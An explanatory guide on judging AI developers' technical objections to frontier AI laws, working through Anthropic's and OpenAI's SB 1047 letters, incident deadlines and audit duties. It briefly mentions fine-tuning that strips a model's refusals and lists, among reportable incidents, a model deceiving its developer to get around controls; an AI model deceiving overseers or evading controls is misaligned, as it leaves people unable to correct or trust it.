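# Weighing AI developers' technical objections to proposed rules

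## Who objects to AI rules on technical grounds, and why regulators depend on them

In AI policy, a technical objection is a claim that a rule is unworkable, harmful or pointless because of how developers build, test or run AI models. Lawmakers hear such claims whenever they propose duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. On June 30, 2025, for example, 33 European startup founders and investors published a letter about the code of practice that the European Union was preparing for general-purpose AI models. They argued that the code was incomplete and that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form." The EU's legal duties for those models were due to start on August 2.

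Part of this was true. Caroli and Uuk (2025), who favor the code, acknowledge in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that it was due in May and came late. The European Commission released the final text on July 10. But Caroli and Uuk add that the duties themselves were in the EU's AI Act, which companies had known about for a year, and that the code was only a voluntary way to show compliance. Three days after the founders' letter, 46 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause.

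An official reading both letters had to work out whether the signers knew something about building AI models that made the date impossible to meet, wanted a delay for other reasons, or both. Anyone could check that the code was unfinished. It is harder to tell whether a company needs the code before it can begin to comply, because that depends on how long its tests take and what its engineers already record.

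### How a frontier model is made

Developers begin with pretraining. Engineers gather a very large body of text, computer code and often images, and set up a neural network governed by billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, the model weights. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The training software measures the error, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this across trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The total arithmetic is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws apply only above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

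During a training run, engineers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. They can forecast this loss fairly well before they start, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities the model will have at that loss. Many disputes over duties that apply before training stem from this difference.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. Fine-tuning continues the model's training, usually on a far smaller set of chosen examples and at far lower cost. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a math problem or fixing a bug, a person or another program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of responses more likely. Developers use the same methods to make models refuse dangerous requests. Anyone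 who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove those refusals.

Developers evaluate a model during training and again before release. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as whether it can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers missed the prompts and tools that bring it out. Most large developers now publish a safety framework, a written plan for running such tests and responding to the results. Some also invite an independent evaluator to test their models or check their practices.

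Developers deploy models in two main ways. They can offer API access, where users send inputs to the developer's computers and receive outputs, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. Or they can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. A duty to keep the power to shut a model down is therefore fairly easy to meet for a company that offers only API access, but nearly impossible for one whose weights are already on other people's machines. Developers also use new models internally before any release, and outsiders see less of this stage than of any other.

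### What only the developer can see

An outsider with API access sees only the model's outputs. The developer also knows how much compute training used, what the training data contains, which runs failed, how unreleased models performed on tests, what internal incidents occurred, and how much staff time a new duty would require. Nearly every technical objection relies on at least one of these facts.

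Governments can see some of this, mostly because the companies let them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Laura Caroli, also defended the EU code and earlier worked on AI policy in the European Parliament. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered mandatory review before release, and in June settled for a voluntary scheme. Officials were reacting to an ability that Anthropic could have learned about first.

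In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do. These groups want binding rules and have their own reasons to stress how little officials know. Still, few developers could deny their basic point, and the groups themselves know little more than the Senate about what happens inside a training run.

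This dependence extends to drafting rules. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. It compared nine frameworks, including a template that Anthropic had written for legislators. The template was the only one that did not require any protection of models against theft or tampering, an omission that CSIS calls surprising. A legislature that copied it would have left out that duty.

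### The rules at issue

Most of the objections in dispute concern a handful of laws and bills.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Dead; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In application since August 2, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Final since July 10, 2025; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 |
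| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025, with later amendments |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 6, 2026; first duties start January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | In committee since July 23, 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No agreed bill; talks had stalled by late September 2026 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state bills. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee the field. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a disaster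 before acting, but complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He also raised a technical objection to using size as a stand-in for danger. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort, since smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who built their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), around the motto "trust but verify" and took no side on any particular bill. SB 53, which followed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but leaves most of the framework's content to them. It omits the earlier shutdown mandate. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry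 time to grow, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Developers now need only disclose whether they use outside assessors. Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter well beyond the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It too lost an audit requirement before taking its final form. Illinois kept its requirement that large developers undergo annual independent audits, which Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes as a first in the nation. The Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028 (Davis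 Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, compares the three state laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to all of them.

The European rules consist of the AI Act and a code of practice. The Act puts documentation and copyright duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It adds testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the few models that it classes as posing systemic risk. Fines were to follow a year after the duties began. The code spells out how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part in working groups and provider workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code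 of Practice published* (2025) describes a draft with two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the final code. So did the French developer Mistral, although its chief executive had signed the July 3 letter asking for a pause. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

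The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its duties rise with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report on it. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pass a yearly audit. The largest would have to retain a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. The bill would also override the overlapping parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

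The Senate has been slower. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those blocks in court. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, three members released the outline of another bipartisan bill on November 19 (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

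### How objections reach officials

The most visible way to object is a letter on a bill. Its signers take a public, dated position, so others can answer it and an official can check a year later who was right. Letters are short, though, and seldom include data. Legislative staff also record positions in their bill analyses. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, with a coalition of technology trade groups, as opposed unless the bill was amended.

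When a federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may file a written comment on the public docket. The agency must address the significant comments before it finalizes the rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious point. This gives developers good reason to report real technical problems, with evidence, but it also rewards filing many doubtful objections. The FRONTIER Act would use this process to settle several of its hardest questions, which are also ones developers know the most about. It would allow 180 days each for rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a substantial change to a model.

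The EU uses a drafting group. Caroli and Uuk mention workshops on the code that were open only to model providers, and say these allowed frank discussion of whether the measures were feasible. One of them represented an advocacy group in the wider process. They find the arrangement understandable but note that civil society had no equivalent. The format lets a regulator question an engineer on the spot and press for detail that a company would not put in a letter, but it excludes rival experts who might have spotted a weak claim.

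Private meetings leave the least evidence of what was argued. One of Reuters's sources for the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the talks. In New York, lawmakers removed the audit clause after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The finished statute does not show whether they did so because companies persuaded them that audits would not work or because the companies disliked audits.

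### Developers, investors and trade associations

Much of what legislatures hear as the view of "the industry" comes from people who have never trained a frontier model. The June 30 letter, for example, came from founders and investors. Some of them may well have known how hard it is for a small company to read a long code, but they had no special insight into how frontier developers test for systemic risk, and the code's strictest chapter applied only to those developers.

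Investors often object on non-technical grounds. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue against state AI bills on constitutional grounds. They say Congress should govern the national market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. A lawyer can judge that argument without knowing anything about training runs, and the firm's closeness to AI companies doesn't make it stronger.

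Trade association staff pass on what members tell them, usually after the members have agreed on a common position, so an official cannot tell which company supplied a claim or whether another member doubted it. An association also does not always speak for the developers a bill would bind. The NYU center reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois law without Anthropic and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum is a partial exception, since its members are the leading developers. According to Caroli and Uuk, it acknowledged in early 2025 that the EU code largely matched the industry's best practice. An official can ask any of these bodies which engineer at which company observed the problem, and then follow up with that company.

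### Two ways to be wrong

An official who misjudges a technical objection may drop a sound rule or enact a defective one. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related dilemma in a passage that the Assembly committee quoted: measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible.

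Legislators are more likely to notice when they pass a defective rule than when they drop a sound one. A defective rule leads to complaints, missed deadlines, paperwork that makes nobody safer, or perhaps a product that a company withholds from the market. Legislators hear about these problems and can fix the rule. When they drop a sound rule, there is usually no visible consequence, because nobody learns what the audit would have found. This probably makes cautious officials more willing to accept objections, at least until an accident draws attention to the missing rule.

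Outside audits may offer a rare chance to test a technical objection against results, because California and New York dropped the requirement and Illinois kept it. If yearly audits in Illinois prove routine after 2028, the case for dropping them elsewhere will look weak. If there are too few competent auditors, Illinois will have been wrong to keep the requirement. The California committee had tried a compromise, keeping the requirement but delaying its start. A delay addresses the objection that there are too few auditors today, but not the claim that nobody can meaningfully audit a safety framework at all, so an official has to know exactly what a company is claiming before choosing a remedy.

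## Separating technical claims from policy preferences in an objection letter

An official can find out exactly what a company is claiming by sorting the statements in its letter into four kinds. A fact from building models is something the company saw while training, testing or running them, such as how long a test took. A forecast is a claim about what will happen if the rule passes, for example that startups will move to another state. A legal reading is a claim about what the text requires or forbids. A preference is a view about who ought to decide, who ought to pay, or how much risk is acceptable.

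Companies rarely separate technical claims from policy preferences, so the official first has to split sentences wherever one part could be true and the next part false. Suppose a company writes, "Our tests change every month, so the state should not fine us over them." That sentence contains a factual claim, a preference, and an unstated forecast that fines would stop the tests from improving. The official then asks what would show each part to be wrong. A part that a test log could disprove is a factual claim about model development. A part that the wording of a clause could disprove is a legal reading, and one that only events after the law takes effect could disprove is a forecast. If two people could agree on the facts, the text and the likely effects but still disagree about a part, it is a preference.

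The same sorting works on claims by a bill's supporters. In its June analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told members the bill's requirements were "not onerous." It pointed out that they applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, which anyone could check in the bill. It added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do, which is a factual claim about companies. Whether the burden is onerous is partly a matter of opinion.

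### What would settle each kind of claim

Checking how the company interprets the bill first saves time. This requires only the bill and a lawyer, and sometimes shows that the company is objecting to a stricter rule than the one legislators wrote. Its facts about the stricter rule then matter much less. If the text is ambiguous, a drafter can often fix it in one line.

When a company cites facts it learned from building models, it should support them with records, preferably ones it made before the dispute began, such as dated versions of a test plan, incident logs, or staff hours. If it has none, an engineer who did the work can answer questions, and other developers can say whether they have seen the same thing.

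An official can't confirm a forecast in advance, but can ask how the rule would produce the predicted effect, how large the effect would be and by what date, and can look at what happened under similar rules elsewhere. Evidence can change people's policy preferences but can't prove one correct. Weighing those preferences is the legislators' job, and a company's engineering experience gives it no special authority over them.

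### Tests that a developer must describe before training

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. Anthropic cited sections and proposed numbers, so readers can compare most of its requests with the clauses they concerned in the July 3 version of the bill, formally titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The California Legislature (2024) passed the final version at the end of August, so readers can also see what became of each request.

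The clearest technical claim was about testing. The July version required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance against catastrophe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Anthropic replied that a frontier training run may last several months, and that specifying every pre-release test comprehensively and reproducibly before starting one was impractical.

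How long training runs last and how quickly tests change are matters of fact. A developer could document them by comparing the test plan from the day a past run began with the tests it used before release, and counting the new ones. Anthropic offered no such comparison, but the claim is plausible because engineers can't reliably forecast which abilities a model will have.

Anthropic's account of what the bill demanded is a legal reading, and it is only partly right. The clause called for tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance, not every test the developer would run. Developers could also change the protocol, as long as they sent the state an updated copy within ten business days, so an engineer who later thought of a better test could have added it. Anthropic's objection still has some merit, because the developer would have had to name satisfactory results for a model that did not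 yet exist.

Legislators rewrote the clause. The final version required the developer to identify a testing procedure before training, but let it record the details of specific tests later, "as and when reasonably possible." The developer still had to keep enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. This dealt with the timing problem and kept most of the original clause's purpose. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it asked for future rules to require more detail about tests, which suggests that its 2024 complaint was at least partly about timing.

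### A clause that could have blocked testing

Anthropic also asked legislators to remove a "potential catch-22." It said the bill could be read as preventing external testing of a model before anyone had tested it. A reader can check this without knowing anything about AI except that testers have to run a model to test it.

The July version of the bill set out what a developer had to do "before using a covered model." A covered model was one above the bill's size and cost thresholds. The first duty was to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Read literally, this required developers to finish the assessment before using the model, but nobody can assess a model fully without using it. A court would probably have avoided that absurd reading, but the wording allowed it. The next subsection made the problem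 slightly worse because it referred to using a model "commercially or publicly," so a lawyer could argue that "using" on its own meant any use.

The final version exempted use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, and legislators added the same exemption to the bill's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk. The July ban had covered only commercial or public use. The final ban covered all use outside the exemption, which would include a company's own programmers working with an unreleased model. Anthropic was right about the ambiguity, but legislators also broadened developers' duty when they fixed it.

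### From immature testing to no penalties before harm

The most important passage in the letter mixes several kinds of claim. Anthropic reported that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying it to a first product launch "uncovered many ambiguities." It concluded that such a young field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement." It added that the bill and state agencies might well be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

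The ambiguities are a fact Anthropic learned from experience, and it could have documented them by listing the unclear clauses, explaining how staff interpreted each one during the launch, and showing what the company later rewrote. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic reported that it had by then applied the policy to two major launches and found it effective, and a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. Both reports can be true, since a plan can work tolerably well with some unclear clauses. An official should consider both when judging the argument against enforcement.

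The warning that the state will choose the wrong standards is a forecast, and the ambiguities give it some support. If the people who wrote a plan struggled to apply it, officials with less experience might do worse. But the same struggle also supports outside oversight, because a company that has to interpret its own unclear plan during a product launch has a reason to choose the convenient meaning. Whether the state should be able to penalize the company before anyone gets hurt then depends largely on a policy preference, namely whether a legislator worries more about officials' mistakes or the company's.

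Anthropic's alternative has a similar problem. It proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if the developer's protocol fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to the harm. If nobody yet knows the best practices, a court will also struggle to say whether a developer fell short of them. But a court could examine an actual event and the evidence of what failed, while a regulator would have to write standards for events that have not happened. Liability also leaves companies free to improve their methods, though it works less well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

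The company's legal reading was correct. The July version let the state seek penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in compute costs, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The final version allowed this penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

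The final text limited enforcement before harm more than Anthropic had asked. The company was willing to keep such enforcement against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, or that made materially false statements about one. The final text let the attorney general ask a court to make a developer publish a missing protocol, but not collect the compute-based penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

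Legislators moved the other way on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The July version allowed them only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and the final version dropped that condition. In a second letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the attorney general "retains" broad authority to seek injunctions before any harm. "Retains" is misleading, because the July text had expressly limited that power.

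Press accounts can mislead in the same way. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text still allowed a lawsuit over any violation but restricted the penalty, and harm far smaller than a catastrophe could trigger that penalty.

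### The proposed state agency

Anthropic wanted to remove the bill's new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It described the division's mandate as broad yet vague and said that the agencies involved lacked firsthand experience of developing frontier models. That lack of experience is a fact about the state, which could partly remedy it by hiring. Anthropic also relayed a worry that the division's opinions or political agenda might harm startups and independent developers, which is a forecast. Whether California should have such a regulator, even one that performed well, is a matter of preference.

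Legislators dropped the division but kept the Board of Frontier Models that would have supervised it, and enlarged the board from five members to nine. They gave the existing Government Operations Agency power to issue binding rules for auditors, and moved the first yearly audits forward from 2028 to 2026. In its August letter, Anthropic acknowledged that the division was gone but complained that some of its powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency. An official tracing this request would have to check where the division's powers went as well as whether the division was removed.

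### Reporting an incident in 72 hours or 15 days

The July version required a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Anthropic asked for 15 days. It said, based on its experience deploying models, that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to a potential incident than to help.

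The company mentioned experience but gave no details, such as how many incidents it had handled, how long its staff took to understand them, or who would have written the reports. The forecast about distraction also depends on what a report must contain, which the July clause did not specify. An engineer can write a two-line notice in minutes, but a full account of the cause might take weeks. Even good evidence that three days is too short for a full account would not show that the deadline should be 15 days rather than seven or 30. Choosing among those deadlines is a policy preference about how to weigh the responders' time against early warning for the state.

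Anthropic could have made a better argument from the bill's definitions. An incident could include a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A company may need to investigate to determine whether odd behavior meets that test, so it could not always be sure when its 72 hours had started. Clarifying the definition might have helped more than extending the deadline.

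Legislators kept the 72-hour notice period. In August, Anthropic still called it too short and listed it among the issues they had not addressed, along with the bill's identity checks on cloud customers and its whistleblower protections. But it now thought the burdens of these provisions would probably be manageable if the state implemented them judiciously. An official should not treat this objection as a claim that compliance was impossible, though a manageable deadline may still be a bad one.

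SB 53 adopted the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had proposed, and Anthropic listed it among the things the bill would achieve. During the bill's passage, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a separate 24-hour deadline for reporting to law enforcement any incident that posed an imminent threat. New York then chose 72 hours for its RAISE Act.

The numbers are not directly comparable, because the laws may cover different events. The version of SB 53 that the committee analyzed listed unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that caused injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls. Most of these are easier to recognize than an increase in risk. The committee's two deadlines could also avoid much of the disagreement, because a company could send an urgent warning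 first and the analysis later.

A developer subject to both states' laws will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for any incident that both cover, so California's extra days may make little difference to it. Once companies have reported under the New York rule, an official could compare how long they took to contain incidents before and after it applied. That would be better evidence about distraction than anything the legislature had in 2024.

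### When a fine-tuned model counts as new

Fine-tuning raises the question of who should be responsible for a model that one company trained and another altered. Under the July version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Anthropic proposed a spending threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It said that fine-tuning another developer's model on this scale was rare.

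Whether such projects are rare is a factual question, but much of the evidence is held by the companies that do the fine-tuning and the cloud providers that bill them. Anthropic could not settle it from its own training runs. People who agreed on how rare such projects are could still disagree about who should have the duties.

Anthropic wanted the threshold to be the greater of $10 million and 10% of the original model's compute cost. An originally trained model was covered only if its compute cost more than $100 million, so the 10% figure would nearly always have set the threshold. For a model that cost $1 billion, the threshold would have been $100 million.

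Legislators adopted the $10 million figure but left out the percentage. They also kept the compute threshold, so a fine-tuned model had to pass both tests to count as new. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so any project that passed the compute test would also have passed the dollar test. The new figure would have made no difference until the price of computing fell by about two-thirds. Someone who marked this request simply as "adopted" would have missed how little of it legislators accepted.

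The amendment also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake. The bill placed some duties on the original developer for "covered model derivatives," which were meant to include copies with smaller amounts of fine-tuning. In the final version, the definition of those copies also contains the phrase about costs exceeding $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Legislators almost certainly didn't want that, since cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A careful reader could have found the error without knowing anything about a company's training runs.

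### Deleting or securing dangerous weights

The July version let a court order a developer to delete a model. Anthropic called this an extreme remedy that could destroy an asset created with enormous time and resources. It proposed "full securing" instead, in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those to a high security standard.

Nobody needs a technical expert to establish that the weights are valuable. How well a company can protect the remaining copies from theft is a technical question that outside security specialists can examine. The objection also involves a policy preference about whether a company should keep a valuable asset after it has contributed to serious harm.

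The company did not mention in this passage that the July version allowed deletion only for a model that had already caused harm or been involved in theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described a similar limit in June. Under these limits, late paperwork alone could not have led to deletion. The final bill mentioned neither deletion nor full securing, but it left courts with a general power to issue injunctions, and a judge might conceivably have used it to order either.

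### What adoption is evidence of

Anthropic influenced the bill. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged that many of the amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

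Legislators may accept a request because it is correct, because it requires them to give up little, or because it might win over an opponent. Their decision to limit penalties before harm occurs was mainly about a policy preference, so it could not show that Anthropic had been right about a fact. The evidence for the catch-22 is in the July text, and it would be just as good if legislators had ignored the complaint. California's legislature refused a 15-day deadline for incident reports in 2024 and accepted one in 2025, but the time an engineer needs to understand an incident is unlikely to have changed that much in between.

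### OpenAI's letter and Senator Wiener's reply

On August 21, the day of Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competitiveness. This is a preference about who should regulate. He also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

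Kwon explained one of his forecasts by arguing that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce specialists and so weaken the government's overall expertise. An official could investigate this by asking how many specialists California planned to hire and where they would come from. Kwon offered no evidence from training or testing models that the bill would be hard to follow. His closest claim was that voluntary federal commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices, which if anything suggests that the company could have met some similar duties.

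Silicon Republic reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision and had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable." The first claim is nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models. He objected to a state taking on this work, which is a criticism of the provisions that give the state that work. But he found no fault with how the provisions would operate, including the tests, the thresholds, the shutdown duty, the audits and the reporting deadline. It would have been more accurate for Wiener to say that OpenAI made no technical objection to any provision.

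The second half does not match the letter. Kwon supported the bill's goal and "the intent behind some of its provisions," but he did not call the provisions reasonable or say that OpenAI could implement them. A company may keep quiet about feasibility because it has no complaint, or because it thinks another argument will work better. An official can fairly note that OpenAI could have named an unworkable duty and did not, without treating that silence as an endorsement.

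Wiener also dismissed the prediction that companies would leave as a "tired argument." As Fortune (2024) reported, he said the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. This legal reading fits the final bill's definition of a developer, which does not mention location. If he was right, a company could not escape the bill's duties just by moving its headquarters. His answer does not rule out Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would withhold models from California.

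The two companies differed less in their preferences than in their conclusions. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI was encouraged by progress in Washington. Neither company could predict what Congress would do from its technical work. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law, so Anthropic's forecast has held up better.

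The table lists the main claims in the July letter and OpenAI's forecast about companies leaving, with the check that each needs.

| Claim | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot fully specify tests before a run of several months | Fact, combined with a legal reading | Compare test plans from the start and end of past runs; read the clause on changing the protocol |
| The bill could bar testing before a model has passed tests | Legal reading | Read "before using" in context; ask a lawyer |
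| Applying a safety framework exposed ambiguities | Fact | Ask for the unclear clauses and later revisions |
| The state should not penalize companies before harm | Preference, supported by a forecast | Look at enforcement in comparable fields; leave the choice to legislators |
| California should not create a new agency | Preference, supported by a forecast | Examine hiring plans; follow where the powers would go |
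| Incident reports need 15 days because 72 hours would distract staff | Forecast, combined with a preference | Examine incident logs and the required contents of a report |
| Fine-tuning should create a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost | Preference, supported by a fact | Collect fine-tuning costs; calculate which figure decides |
| Developers should secure dangerous weights and not have to delete them | Preference, combined with a technical question | Have outsiders test the security; read when a court may order deletion |
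| Companies and engineers will leave California | Forecast | Track moves after similar state laws; check whether moving avoids the duties |

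## How much an interested expert's word should count

Some factual claims in a company's letter concern things that only the company has seen, so the official reading it has to decide how far to trust them. The company's interest in the outcome doesn't make a claim false. Anthropic stood to gain from a looser testing clause in SB 1047, but its complaint about setting tests months in advance was still plausible. However, if a company would have objected even to a workable clause, its objection is weak evidence that the clause is unworkable.

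### Putting numbers on an objection

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how weak. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the objection = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the company would object if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would object if the claim were false.

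Suppose an official thinks, before reading a company's objection to a reporting duty, that there is a 0.30 probability that the duty is unworkable. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The official guesses that the company would object with probability 0.95 if the duty were unworkable, and with probability 0.60 if it were workable but a nuisance. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so the objection raises the odds to about 0.68 and the probability to only about 0.40.

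Suppose the official instead obtains evidence that is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, perhaps staff logs from a series of earlier incidents. The odds rise from 0.43 to about 4.3, and the probability rises to about 0.81. These inputs are illustrative, and an official will rarely have good figures for them. The exercise is still useful because the official has to ask what the company would have written if the duty had been workable.

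Throughout the table, the starting probability is 0.30 and the chance of a justified objection is 0.95. Only how likely the company is to object to a workable duty varies.

| Chance of objecting to a workable duty | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an objection | Probability after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
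| 0.95 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, the company objects equally often whether or not it has a point, so the official learns nothing from the objection and the probability stays at 0.30. An official who thinks "they would say that" and then considers the claim less likely than before has overcorrected, unless the company was somehow more likely to object if the claim was false.

A company's silence can be more informative than an objection. In the third row, the company often complains about workable duties, so its silence about this one lowers the probability of a real problem from 0.30 to 0.05. This calculation assumes that a company with a real technical complaint nearly always makes it. OpenAI's 2024 letter on SB 1047 did not call any duty unworkable, but an official could not simply apply the 0.05 figure to that letter, because OpenAI may have preferred to argue about federal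 authority. If the chance of a technical objection were 0.60 with a real problem and 0.40 without one, silence would lower the probability only to 0.22.

A statement against the speaker's own interest is strong evidence. For example, a company has little motive to say that it can meet an expensive requirement if it can't.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists have modeled what a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the outcome. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into models where speakers can say anything without penalty and models where they can hide information but cannot lie about it.

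The deadline for reporting an incident is an example from the first group. Suppose the official wants to give engineers exactly as long as they need to understand an incident, but knows only that this is between 0 and 30 days, with every value equally likely. The company knows the true figure but wants three days more than it needs. If the official took exact figures at face value, a company that needed 10 days would ask for 13. The official would expect this and subtract three, so the company would ask for still more, and soon the official could learn nothing from the exact figures.

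The company can still be honest if it says only whether it needs more or less than nine days. The official then sets the deadline in the middle of the range indicated, at 4.5 days if the answer is "less" and 19.5 if it is "more". A company that needs exactly nine days wants 12, which is equally far from both deadlines, so it gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other. Companies that need less than nine days prefer the shorter deadline, and those that need more prefer the longer one. If both sides' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the deadline and the one they want, no finer set of answers would keep the company honest. If the company wanted at least 7.5 days more than it needed, the official could learn nothing from its answer.

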